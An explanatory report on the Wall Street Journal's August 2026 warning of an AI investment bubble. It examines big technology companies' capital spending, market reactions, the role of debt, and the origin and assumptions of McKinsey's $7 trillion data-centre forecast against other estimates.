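# The Wall Street Journal's August 2026 warning of an AI bubble and the $7 trillion behind it

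## What is a bubble, and what did the AI boom look like in mid-2026?

At the start of August 2026 The Wall Street Journal warned of a bubble in artificial intelligence (AI). It argued that recent stock-market bubbles had burst without much wider harm, but that investment in AI was creating a greater danger. The consultancy McKinsey had estimated that spending on data centres would total about $7 trillion by 2030, and companies were borrowing a growing share of the money. A handful of American technology companies had already spent over a trillion dollars on computers and the buildings that house them, and in July many investors had sold shares in the chip makers that supply these companies.

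### Bubbles and overbuilding

A bubble is a rise in asset prices or investment that later earnings cannot justify and that ends in a sharp fall. Bubbles are hard to identify as they form because a share is a claim on a company's future profits, so anyone who pays a high price for one is making a forecast. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year and investors value it at $50 billion. That price is a bargain if profits soon grow to $5 billion but far too high if they stay at $1 billion, and buyers cannot tell at the time which will happen. Even a crash does not immediately show whether the earlier price was too high. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after 1999, yet people who bought at the peak and held on still did very well.

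The usual measure, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share, gave little sign of a bubble among the companies doing the spending. In late July 2026, Microsoft's shares traded at 19 times expected profits, below their ten-year average of 27, and Meta's traded at about 14 times, below an average of 20 (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). But these ratios depend on profit forecasts, which could be wrong. Brad Warden, a fund manager at Nomura Asset Management, thinks the spending will pay off but still called the companies "guilty until proven innocent".

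Overinvestment is a different problem from a bubble. It means putting more money into real assets, such as buildings and machines, than customers will ever repay by using them. If a town needs one toll bridge and investors bid the bridge company's shares up to three times what the tolls can support, that is a bubble in share prices. When it ends, the last buyers lose money, but the town still has the bridge it needs. If three families instead each build a bridge there with their savings and never sell a share, no share price moves. But there is only enough traffic to fill one bridge, so the steel and labour in the other two are wasted.

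In mid-2026, people who feared a price bubble looked first at chip makers, because an index of their shares had doubled in the first half of the year. Microsoft's critics were instead asking whether it was building the wrong things, or too many of them, as it headed for record spending. Its shares had fallen 21% since January. Investors could lose money even if AI succeeded as a technology. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Ovide (2026), in *The biggest gamble in the U.S. economy is starting to look riskier*, that AI was not going away but that the companies might never make money on it.

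Borrowing makes either kind of mistake more costly. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to make an investment larger, magnifies both gains and losses. A family that buys a $100 million bridge with its own savings loses a fifth of its money if the bridge is worth only $80 million. A family that put in $20 million and borrowed the rest loses its whole investment, and if the value drops any further, the lender loses money too.

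### Where the money comes from and where it goes

A data centre is a large building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. AI companies need data centres to train their models and to run them whenever a customer uses one. Much of the cost is in the computers. At Alphabet, Google's parent, servers accounted for about 60% of spending on technical infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and buildings and networking equipment accounted for the other 40%.

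Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, where other firms rent computing power over the internet. Sources disagree on how many there are. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth in a yearly series by the technology blog Platformonomics, lists four: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. It criticises the longer lists used by the bank Morgan Stanley, which counts 11, and the research firm Synergy, which counts 21. The research group Epoch AI adds Oracle to the four, and estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta fits the label loosely, since it has no cloud business and uses its data centres mainly for its own services and advertising.

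Money enters this system from customers and investors. Businesses and individuals buy chatbots, coding tools and other AI software, either directly from model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic or through cloud companies that resell access. Investors buy stakes in the model makers. The model makers spend much of this money renting computing power from the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers add their own earnings from advertising, shopping and software, and spend the total on chips from companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Micron, and on land, construction and electrical equipment.

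Some of the money circulates among the same companies. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also sells it computing (Amazon, 2026). Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Amazon recorded the Anthropic gain because investors had valued the company more highly, without any sale to a customer. The same release lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the customers with multi-year commitments to use Amazon's own AI chips. Whether the hyperscalers' bet pays off therefore depends partly on whether those two companies can keep raising the money to honour their contracts, as the Chinese finance portal 金融界 pointed out in *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026).

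How far it depends on them is less clear. Microsoft (2026) told analysts that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in cloud revenue for the year to June came from customers other than the leading model makers. Its future orders depend more on those companies. Microsoft's signed but unfulfilled contracts grew 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI.

### Capital expenditure from 2024 to 2026

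Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost over the years the asset should last, rather than charging it all against profit in the year the company pays it. The yearly charge is called depreciation, and it reflects the asset wearing out or becoming obsolete. If a company pays $6 billion for chips that should last six years, its cash falls by $6 billion at once, but depreciation reduces its profit by only $1 billion in each of those years.

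That gap was very wide in 2026. Meta (2026) reported second-quarter capex of $31.1 billion and a charge of $6.4 billion for depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent for intangible assets). Net income was $15.8 billion, but free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capex, was $784 million, down from $8.5 billion a year earlier. Meta will record the rest of the depreciation in later years, whether or not the equipment earns anything.

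The four largest spenders put $251 billion into capital expenditure in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, according to the blog Platformonomics. *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the blog's later tally, shows that their plans for 2026 kept growing through the year.

| Company | Spent in 2025 ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of January ($bn) | Plan for 2026, as of July ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 134.7 | 200 | 220 |
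| Alphabet | 91.5 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 130–145 |
| Total | 416 | about 630–660 | 720–745 |

The July plans come to nearly three times what the same companies spent in 2024. The four spent just under $305 billion in the first half of 2026, and to meet their plans they would have to increase spending steeply in the second half, to about as much as they spent in all of 2025.

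Not all of this money goes to AI computing. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite network, and its cloud division accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion in 2025. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. Gerut (2026), in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, reported that Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, attributed the rise from $200 billion to $220 billion to more expensive memory chips.

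Microsoft's figure, by contrast, should be adjusted upward. In July the company cut its forecast for calendar 2026 spending from $190 billion to about $175 billion, without cancelling anything, because it now expected its data centres to last 25 years instead of 15. Accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of a building's life much like a purchase, and Microsoft counts such "finance leases" as capex. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 25 years is more likely to count as ordinary rent, which Microsoft leaves out of the total. Adding back the $15 billion brings the four companies' planned spending to $735–760 billion.

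Choices like this partly explain why published totals disagree. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* notes that some companies include finance leases in their capex and others do not. It used regulatory filings and included Oracle, and found that five companies spent nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held. Goldman Sachs put spending by the biggest technology firms at $700 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). For the four companies usually counted, Wittenstein and Vlastelica report that analysts' estimates from just before the last results averaged $724 billion for 2026 and nearly $950 billion for 2027. All of these counts show spending far above the year before, though they differ by tens of billions of dollars.

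### The stock market on 1 August 2026

Estimates of how much of the American stock market depends on AI vary with which companies are counted. The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, weights each company by its market value. At the end of June 2026 the ten largest made up about 38% of the index, about ten percentage points more than the leading companies of the dot-com era did, according to Chase's *Economic outlook* (2026). That share is only a rough measure of exposure to AI, because the ten include Apple, which has avoided spending heavily on AI.

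Broader definitions of an AI company give larger shares. Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis* (2026) reports a tally by BestBrokers in which 218 companies with some role in AI make up 62% of the index, with chip and hardware suppliers alone making up 18%. That definition covers more than two fifths of the companies in the index, so it is too loose to show how much value would be lost if AI disappointed. Axios writes that AI's "big spenders" make up nearly half of the market, but the hyperscalers alone cannot account for that much if the ten largest companies of any kind make up 38%.

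For three years, the S&P 500's rise had depended heavily on the "Magnificent Seven" (the four big spenders plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla). By late July 2026, the S&P 500 was up 8.3% for the year, but an index of the seven was down 3.7%, and Apple had contributed more to the market's rise than any other company. AI seems to have lifted share prices in 2026 mostly through the companies that receive AI spending. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which follows 30 chip makers, rose 101% in six months.

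Then it fell 17% in July, though it was still about two thirds above where it had started the year. The S&P 500 had peaked on 2 June. Shortly before the last round of company results, CTV News reported that the index had slipped only a little over 2% since then, and that about two thirds of its companies had gained. Investors were more nervous than the index suggests. Chip shares had moved by 5% or more in a day 17 times in 2026, matching the most since 2008, and South Korea's market, which depends heavily on two memory-chip makers, had crashed.

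Investors had also changed their minds about capex. On 23 July Alphabet's shares fell more than 7%, their worst day in over a year, after the company raised its spending plans and reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. The shares fell even though Alphabet's cloud revenue had grown 82%. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had once cheered every increase in capex, but had become "obsessed with it" and now wanted less.

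A week later, investors' reactions split. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares rose nearly 9% in after-hours trading on 29 July, while Meta's fell 7.5%. Amazon's rose more than 9% the next evening. Microsoft and Amazon had fast-growing cloud sales, unlike Meta, but this doesn't explain the reaction to Alphabet, whose cloud business was growing fastest of all. Amazon's free cash flow over the past twelve months was also negative.

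By 1 August, opinion was sharply divided. Matt Orton, a strategist at Raymond James Investment Management, told Ovide that "a lot of investors have lost their minds" and were ignoring AI's potential in their panic. The bank UBS stayed positive about AI but estimated that the hyperscalers' capex would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and saw a growing risk that AI spending would be lower in 2028 than in 2027.

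On Microsoft's call, an analyst asked how the company would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Amy Hood, the finance chief, replied that demand still exceeded supply, and that about two thirds of the quarter's capex had gone on short-lived equipment, mostly chips, which Microsoft can order at fairly short notice. If demand weakened, it would slow those orders. That would limit future spending but wouldn't recover the money spent on chips already installed, which lose value fastest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone in the business was reading a book called *1873*, named for the year a panic over American railway finance set off a long depression.

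## What did the Wall Street Journal article argue?

The English text of the Wall Street Journal's article was not available, so this section relies on summaries that Russian-language outlets published on 2 August 2026. Because these are translations, they convey the Journal's meaning but not its exact words.

None of the summaries gives the Journal's headline or names the author. The fullest, Life.ru's *WSJ предупредила о риске пузыря ИИ из-за $7 трлн инвестиций* (2026), links to a page in the stocks section of the Journal's website. *WSJ* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, links to the same page. Its address contains the words "stock market bubbles recovery". Newspapers often form such addresses from a working headline, so the words suggest the subject but don't establish the title. The Journal had published the article by 7:55 on Sunday morning in New York (14:55 in Moscow),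 when RT posted its summary.

It is also unclear whether the piece was a news report or a column, though a column or signed analysis seems more likely from its tone. The Journal keeps its editorials and guest essays in a separate opinion section, but its market columnists appear alongside the financial news. РИА Новости's *WSJ предупредила об опасности инвестиций в ИИ* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, quotes a long passage in which the writer says that "we" are heading somewhere dangerous and predicts a crash, which reporters seldom do in their own voice. But the "we" may be a translator's choice. Зеркало.az's *США приближаются к зоне риска из-за огромных инвестиций в ИИ* (2026), an Azerbaijani site's apparent reprint from the agency TASS, says instead that the United States is heading there.

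### The argument step by step

The outlets present the Journal's points in different orders. Arranged so that each prepares for the next, they are:

1. Small bubbles have burst in recent years without serious harm to the economy.
2. They did little damage because they had little to do with credit.
3. When AI shares have fallen, gains in other industries have mostly made up for the losses.
4. One day a bubble will burst and take the whole market down with it.
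5. AI is now heading into a danger zone because of the money going into it. The estimated $7 trillion of spending on data centres is enough to hurt the economy badly if productivity growth does not justify it.
6. Companies are borrowing more to invest in AI. If it proves to be a bubble, the financial system will therefore suffer as well, and the market could not ignore that.

Productivity growth is the rise in what an economy produces per hour worked.

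These claims need different kinds of support. Anyone can check against market prices that small bubbles burst and that other shares rose while AI shares fell. The point about credit is an explanation of those events, so it could be wrong even if they happened. The market-wide crash is a forecast, and the damage from AI spending would follow only if productivity disappoints.

### Why credit matters

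The explanation depends on who bears the loss. Suppose investors put $1 billion of their own savings into a company's shares and the shares become worthless. The investors are poorer and may spend less, but they owe nothing. If a bank had lent them $800 million of that money and they could repay none of it, the bank would bear that loss. A bank that started with $1 billion in capital to absorb losses would have $200 million left and would have to cut back its lending, so a bakery that never owned a share may be unable to borrow for a new oven.

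History gives this reasoning some support. Basis Point Insight's *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* cites a well-known paper which found that many share-price bubbles since the Second World War passed without a financial crisis. The paper also warned that such bubbles can set off a crisis when borrowed money feeds them. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes*, a column by economists, makes a similar case about AI. It argues that a bubble around a new technology can bring real benefits if shareholders fund it, and that policymakers need not worry even if those shareholders lose heavily. The column makes exceptions for booms that rely on bank credit, which was also the Journal's worry, and for booms that encourage people to take more risk elsewhere in the financial system. The second kind could occur even if AI companies themselves borrowed nothing.

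The recent bubbles are weaker evidence than the longer history because they were both small and light on debt. Either feature could have protected the economy, and we can't tell from these cases which one mattered. Calling them "small" also partly assumes the answer, since nobody would use that word for a bubble that had brought down the whole market. The AI boom is neither small nor light on debt, so these cases offer little reassurance about it, but they also don't show that the danger comes from debt rather than size.

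### Offsetting gains and the crash to come

According to *WSJ*, a summary of the article by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, the gains almost completely offset the losses. This fits the American market in July 2026, when the S&P 500 held nearly steady while chip makers' shares fell sharply.

But investors who sell AI shares need somewhere else to put their money. The Journal's example, according to Life.ru, was South Korea's memory-chip makers. *WSJ* (2026), in the trade magazine Внешнеэкономические связи, adds that their sudden fall brought down the national index and briefly halted trading. Gains elsewhere were not enough to hold up a market that depends so heavily on two companies. The American market is much broader, though its largest companies also carry great weight. Investors therefore can't count on gains in other shares to offset losses, even though they had done so up to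 that point.

The article seems to recognise this in its forecast of a market-wide crash. РИА Новости quotes the forecast just before the sentences on AI, but an ellipsis shows that text between them was cut, so the forecast may have been about bubbles in general and not about AI. Зеркало.az places it directly after the point about offsetting gains, which suggests that other shares have made up for the losses until now, but that one day a fall will be too big for them to offset.

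The two also differ on how sure the Journal was. РИА Новости has it saying that a bubble "will" take the market down, while Зеркало.az has it saying that a collapse "may" do so. With "may", the sentence is hardly a prediction. Even with "will", it gives no date or size, so a year without a crash could not prove it wrong. AI-related shares did plunge in November, as the economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), though he was less confident in calling AI a bubble than he had been about housing 20 years earlier. A fall in those shares would confirm the forecast only if the rest of the market fell too.

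### What puts AI in the danger zone

In much of its warning, the Journal describes how bad an AI failure would be, and it says less about how likely one is. Higher stakes don't make failure more likely. Someone who bets $1,000 on a coin toss is no more likely to lose than someone who bets $10, but losing would hurt more.

Larger spending plans raise the cost of failure and also make failure more likely, because more investment needs more growth to pay it back. A rise in productivity that would justify $3 trillion of data centres might fall well short of justifying $7 trillion.

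Judging by the summaries, the Journal did not say that AI was already a bubble. Илюхин (2026) wrote in *Пузырь от инвестиций в ИИ скоро может лопнуть*, on the state news site Вести, that AI may turn out to be one if productivity growth does not justify the investment. That condition is sensible because, in August 2026, most of the earnings that would settle the question were still years away.

However, productivity is an imperfect test for investors, because the companies that paid for AI do not always share in the economy's gains. AI could, for example, save businesses $500 billion a year while competition among AI companies pushes prices so low that they collect only $100 billion of it. The economy would be more productive by the full $500 billion, but the owners of the data centres might still be unable to repay their loans.

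At a conference in Shanghai in October, Bank of America's global chief economist, Claudio Irigoyen, argued that every layer of the AI industry, from energy and chips to cloud computing and models, tends to reward one or a few winners. His remarks were reported in *全球AI投资热背后风险多大？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. In his view, each company invests to be among the winners, and since they cannot all win, together they are bound to invest too much, even though each is acting sensibly.

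The Journal's point about productivity is therefore best read as a test for the economy as a whole. Whether the damage reaches the financial system depends on whether the companies that borrowed earn enough to repay their debts. The summaries treat these two tests as one. AI could make the whole economy more productive and still leave lenders with losses if those companies earn too little.

### Russell Napier and the banks

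Life.ru names one person the Journal interviewed, the strategist Russell Napier. Napier is a financial historian based in Edinburgh who worked in Hong Kong through the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and writes an investment report for large institutions. His book *Anatomy of the Bear* studies four major low points of the American stock market. Life.ru's one-sentence summary of his view is that because the banking system is sound, there is room for new waves of investment even if individual markets fall sharply.

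Внешнеэкономические связи attributes a fuller version of this point to unnamed specialists, and it probably draws on the same part of the Journal article. In that version, sound banks can absorb the shock of a burst bubble, but their soundness also means credit will be available to inflate another one, which worries observers.

In a separate interview with McAlvany Weekly Commentary, Napier said that commercial banks make most of the world's money, which they do by lending. When a bank lends a company $10 million, it credits the company's account with $10 million of new money that the company can spend. After a crash, a boom that depended only on savings would have to wait until people had saved again, but banks that come through unharmed can start lending for the next boom at once. This is probably the reasoning behind the remark in the Journal, though this is an inference.

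Napier also gives a reason to look at private borrowing in particular. In a podcast interview, The Most Important Thing's *Prof. Russell Napier*, he said that Ireland's government owed only about 33% of the country's yearly output before the 2008 crisis. Private-sector debt brought the country down, and no one could have seen that danger from the government's accounts alone. His example supports the Journal's attention to how AI companies pay for their data centres.

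Napier also called the main American share indices "grossly overvalued and grossly overowned" in the second part of the interview, The Most Important Thing's *The Hidden History of Financial Markets That Could Save Your Portfolio*. He compared share prices with companies' average profits over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation. By that measure the S&P 500 stood at nearly 40 times profits, against less than 10 times in 1949.

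Napier expects governments with too much debt to make pension funds and other savings institutions buy government bonds. He argues that the institutions will have to sell other assets, most likely shares, to pay for them. Foreigners also own about $34 trillion of American assets that they could sell fairly easily, and some may need to bring that money home. American shares could therefore fall a long way even if no banks fail and AI succeeds, so Napier's remark about sound banks is not an argument for holding AI shares.

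Napier does not offer much help with timing either. When asked why he had written about market bottoms and not tops, he replied that it is exceptionally difficult to know when exuberance at the top will end. The Journal may not honestly be able to give a more precise forecast than "one day."

His remark also holds only if the banks stay sound, and the growth of AI debt is a reason to ask whether they will. At the Shanghai conference, Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, said that most of the lending to AI companies comes from large, well-capitalized American banks, and that weaker regional banks have stayed out. He thought individual lenders outside the banking system might get into trouble, but considered a wider crisis very unlikely.

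Two other speakers were more worried about those outside lenders. Irigoyen pointed to private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers rather than by banks or through public bond markets. In that market, it is hard to see who owes what to whom, and Irigoyen recalled that before Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, banks had not understood how exposed they were to one another. Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, said that about 30% of private credit's funding comes from banks, so losses could reach them indirectly. Knot estimated that debt pays for about a third of AI investment, and such figures usually understate the total.

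Rubin's argument is stronger for the bank loans he described, but it does not resolve Knot's point, because a bank can have ample capital and still not know where all its risks lie. This leaves some tension in the Journal's argument. The growth of AI debt matters less than the warning implies if banks can absorb an AI crash as easily as they absorbed the smaller ones, but if they cannot, Napier's next wave of investment would be delayed.

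### A warning or an explanation?

The Russian headlines present the article as a warning about AI, but most of the reasoning preserved in the summaries explains why the market had coped so well: the bubbles were small, they involved little credit, other shares rose, and the banks were sound. The page's URL also suggests this focus, since it mentions bubbles and recovery but not AI. The line saying that the market could not ignore a blow to lenders makes most sense in an article about what the market had managed to ignore.

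The summaries don't show how much space the Journal gave to each part, because news agencies pick out the most alarming lines. The article was most likely meant to explain the market's resilience, with AI as the case where that resilience might fail. Its serious warning was aimed at investors who had watched several bubbles burst harmlessly and might expect the same from a much larger one built partly on debt.

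## Where does the $7 trillion come from, and what does it count?

The $7 trillion comes from McKinsey's *The cost of compute*, published on 28 April 2025, fifteen months before the Journal's article. It estimated that the world's data centres would need $6.7 trillion of investment by 2030, which its headline rounded to $7 trillion. AI would account for $5.2 trillion, and ordinary computing such as storage, websites and business software for the other $1.5 trillion.

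McKinsey has since repeated the number without recalculating it. Its March 2026 article *The $7 trillion data center build-out*, which advises makers of transformers and cooling systems, gives the same total with no new breakdown. *Data centers*, from mid-2026, cites that article for the total. *Colocation data centers*, also from 2026, uses almost exactly the 2025 capacity forecast. It is unclear which of these the Journal's writer consulted, but they all trace back to April 2025. The figure in the Journal's August 2026 article therefore rested on assumptions made before the largest technology companies set their 2026 spending plans.

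### What the money would buy

Nearly two thirds of the money would buy servers and storage. McKinsey's *The data center dividend* divides the $6.7 trillion into about $3.5 trillion for servers, $0.8 trillion for storage, $0.8 trillion for electrical and cooling equipment, $0.6 trillion for labour, $0.4 trillion for power generation and $0.3 trillion for building shells and sites. Land and network connections come to about $0.1 trillion each.

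McKinsey assigns 60% of the AI portion to chips and computing hardware, 25% to "energizers" and 15% to land, materials and construction. Energizers include utilities and the firms that make cooling systems, transformers and backup generators. Most of that 25% goes to this equipment rather than to power stations.

The total leaves out software, as well as what cloud companies and AI developers spend on automation and research, because McKinsey could not separate that spending from the companies' wider research budgets. McKinsey says the $5.2 trillion is probably an undercount for this reason. The forecast covers only capital expenditure, so it also excludes running costs such as electricity bills and salaries.

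### How the forecast works

Forecasters measure data centres by the electricity they can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Estimate how many gigawatts customers will need in 2030, and subtract what already exists.
2. Multiply the difference by the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt.
3. Add the cost of replacing chips that wear out or become obsolete along the way.

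The first step involves the most guesswork. McKinsey's *Data center demands* shows total capacity growing from 82 GW in 2025 to 219 GW in 2030, with AI's part growing from 44 GW to 156 GW. This growth depends on how many businesses find AI worth paying for and how much computing each task takes. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model for about one eighteenth the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey assumed that savings like this would not reduce demand much, because developers would use them to run more experiments and train more models. That assumption could easily have been wrong, but spending since then gives no sign that it was.

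For the third step, McKinsey assumed that owners replace AI chips every four years, according to the method notes reproduced in *AI Capex Demands Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart from the Japanese bank MUFG.

A simplified version with round numbers comes close to McKinsey's result. Suppose the world has 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2025 and needs 155 GW by the end of 2030, so that companies must build 125 GW. Each new gigawatt costs $13 billion for the building with its cooling and electrical systems, $2.5 billion for power supply and $18 billion for computing equipment, or $33.5 billion in all. That makes $4.2 trillion. With a four-year life, the chips in the original 30 GW need replacing before 2031, and so do those in roughly 30 GW built in 2025 and 2026. Replacing the equipment in 60 GW at $18 billion each adds $1.1 trillion, for a total of about $5.3 trillion.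 (The $18 billion is a value that makes the sum work, not a price McKinsey published, and the example replaces each chip only once.)

Small changes move the total a long way:

- If demand in 2030 is 20% higher, at 186 GW, companies must build 156 GW, and the total rises by about $1 trillion to $6.3 trillion. If demand is 20% lower, it falls to $4.2 trillion.
- If computing equipment costs 25% more, the total rises to $6.1 trillion.
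- If chips last six years instead of four, only the original 30 GW needs new ones before 2031, and the total falls to $4.7 trillion.

Higher demand and more expensive chips together would bring the total to about $7.3 trillion. But demand and chip prices may not change independently. Lee and Greenbaum (2026) point out in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, that buyers may respond to cheaper computing by using more of it, in which case lower chip prices would save little. They consider the useful life of chips the most influential assumption. Nvidia releases a much better generation every year, which gives owners a reason to replace chips early. But rental prices for its older A100 and H100 chips were still high enough in 2026 to suggest useful lives of five or six years or more. Lee and Greenbaum add that these high prices could simply reflect the shortage of computing power,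 so they may not last.

Demand varies much more across McKinsey's own AI scenarios than it does in the example. The breakdown comes from MUFG's copy of the chart, and its parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Scenario | AI capacity added, 2025–2030 | Total | Computing equipment | Buildings and their systems | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 GW | $3.7tn | $2.6tn | $1.0tn | $0.2tn |
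| Baseline | 125 GW | $5.2tn | $3.3tn | $1.6tn | $0.3tn |
| Accelerated | 205 GW | $7.9tn | $4.7tn | $2.6tn | $0.6tn |

The highest of McKinsey's three totals is more than twice the lowest. The $7 trillion comes from adding ordinary computing to the baseline case. McKinsey did not assign probabilities to the cases.

For each added gigawatt, buildings cost about $12.8 billion in all three scenarios, but computing equipment costs $33 billion in the constrained scenario and only $23 billion in the accelerated one. This is probably because owners have to replace the chips in existing data centres however few new ones they build. If demand disappoints, spending would therefore fall by less than construction does, at least while owners still think the old sites are worth re-equipping.

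McKinsey's prices now look low. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus in the United States costs about $41 billion, around two thirds of it for computing equipment. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions add up to about $44 billion. With computing equipment at Van Nieuwerburgh's price of roughly $27 billion per gigawatt, the example above would come to $6.9 trillion. At 2026 prices, the AI portion alone might cost about as much as the Journal's total.

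### Period, place and purpose

The $7 trillion is a conditional forecast. McKinsey estimated what companies would need to spend to keep pace with demand, which may differ from what they will spend. The number comes from a "TAM" (total addressable market) model, a term that usually means the most that sellers in a market could hope to collect. When the forecast came out, *Is $7 trillion really the magic number* (IT Brew, 2025) quoted one expert who said the figure was "not out of bounds", but only in "an idealized situation" in which demand continued on its current curve.

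The $6.7 trillion includes spending for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026, so it is not a forecast for "the next four years" counted from August 2026. McKinsey describes the period as five years, but its numbers cover six. The 125 GW of added AI capacity in its forecast combines the 112 GW increase between the 2025 and 2030 totals with the 13 GW added during 2025.

By a rough calculation, companies following McKinsey's projection would have spent about $1.3 trillion by the end of July 2026, leaving $5.4 trillion for the remaining four years and five months. McKinsey expected AI capacity additions to rise from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. Spreading the $5.2 trillion in the same proportions gives about $550 billion for 2025 and $650 billion for 2026. Ordinary computing adds around $250 billion a year if its share is spread evenly.

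The $7 trillion is a worldwide total. McKinsey expected a little over 40% of the spending, or somewhat under $3 trillion, to take place in the United States. The American share of AI investment has been higher so far. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts it at $581 billion out of about $1 trillion for the year. The American part is the better starting point for judging the risk to the American economy, though companies based there also build abroad.

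Of the total, $1.5 trillion, or more than a fifth, has nothing to do with AI. That split is uncertain, because the same building can house both AI and other work, and forecasters disagree about how to sort them. McKinsey counts more than half of the world's data center capacity in 2025 as AI, and about 70% in 2030. The *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* from JLL, a property company, puts AI at about a quarter of workloads in 2025 and perhaps half by 2030. Workloads and capacity are different measures, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

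### Other forecasts

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated worldwide data-centre spending at about $3 trillion for 2025 to 2028. That is less per year than McKinsey's figure, partly because it stops before the years when McKinsey expected the most construction. In June 2026 JPMorgan raised its forecast by $400 billion, to about $5.5 trillion by 2030 (TechNews, *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元*, 2026). In November the International Energy Agency put the figure at $4 trillion by 2030 (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026).

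| Forecast | Date | Amount | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | April 2025 | $6.7tn | 2025–2030 | World, all data centres |
| McKinsey, AI portion | April 2025 | $5.2tn | 2025–2030 | World, AI only |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | about $3tn | 2025–2028 | World, data centres |
| Lee and Greenbaum | May 2026 | $7.6tn | 2026–2031 | World, AI only |
| JPMorgan, in TechNews | June 2026 | about $5.5tn | to 2030 | World, AI and data centres |
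| Van Nieuwerburgh | September 2026 | $10.3tn | 2025–2032 | United States, AI build-out |
| International Energy Agency, in Morales | November 2026 | $4tn | to 2030 | Data centres |

Lee and Greenbaum's total is considerably higher than McKinsey's on a like-for-like basis, though the two look close. The yearly figures in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* rise from $765 billion in 2026 to more than $1.6 trillion in 2031. The figures for 2026 to 2030 add up to about $6 trillion, while McKinsey's figure for AI is $5.2 trillion over a period one year longer.

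McKinsey starts its estimate from customers' demand for computing, while Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales. They assume that Nvidia collects 75% of all spending on AI computing, then work out how many buildings and how much power the chips would need. They call the result a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast. Because it assumes the chip sales, it isn't separate evidence that the demand exists.

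Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the outlier. It covers two more years than McKinsey's but only the United States, and is still more than 50% higher. It assumes that American developers will complete 183 GW by 2032 while also spending on another 118 GW due later. It is doubtful that they can. McKinsey's *Powering AI* (2026) found that requests to connect large sites to the American grid were nine times the demand it expected in 2030, because developers file the same project in several places to see which gets power first. Even contracted and high-confidence projects were twice the expected demand. Van Nieuwerburgh's number is best read as the cost of building everything in a very large pipeline.

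Several other forecasts give spending in a single year but are easy to mistake for running totals. Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030* reported an earlier forecast by the research firm Dell'Oro of $1.7 trillion "by 2030". The same forecast had spending approaching $1 trillion in 2026 alone, so the $1.7 trillion must be for 2030 itself. By August the firm had raised its 2030 figure to more than $3 trillion, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Dell'Oro lifts data centre capex forecast on AI demand*. Dell'Oro cited higher spending plans at the largest cloud companies, an expected increase in power capacity, and higher material costs. Steady growth from $1 trillion in 2026 to $3 trillion in 2030 would total about $9 trillion over those five years.

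Others expect much slower growth. The consultancy Bain thinks annual spending on AI infrastructure may reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). The accounting firm PwC expects data-centre investment of $1.8 trillion a year in 2050, according to Fox Business' *AI infrastructure investment projected to top $31T by 2050*. That is well below what Dell'Oro expects for 2030. PwC's range for total spending up to 2050 runs from $22 trillion to nearly $50 trillion. The exact figure of $7 trillion deserves little weight, because forecasters disagree this widely and one of them nearly doubled its number in seven months. The order of magnitude is more reliable, since every worldwide total in the table is in the trillions.

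Gartner and McKinsey forecast similar growth in data-centre capacity, to about 2.7 to 2.8 times its 2025 level by 2030. Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects power demand to rise from 104 GW to 290 GW, while McKinsey expects it to rise from 82 GW to 219 GW. Gartner's figures are higher in both years, probably because it defines capacity more broadly.

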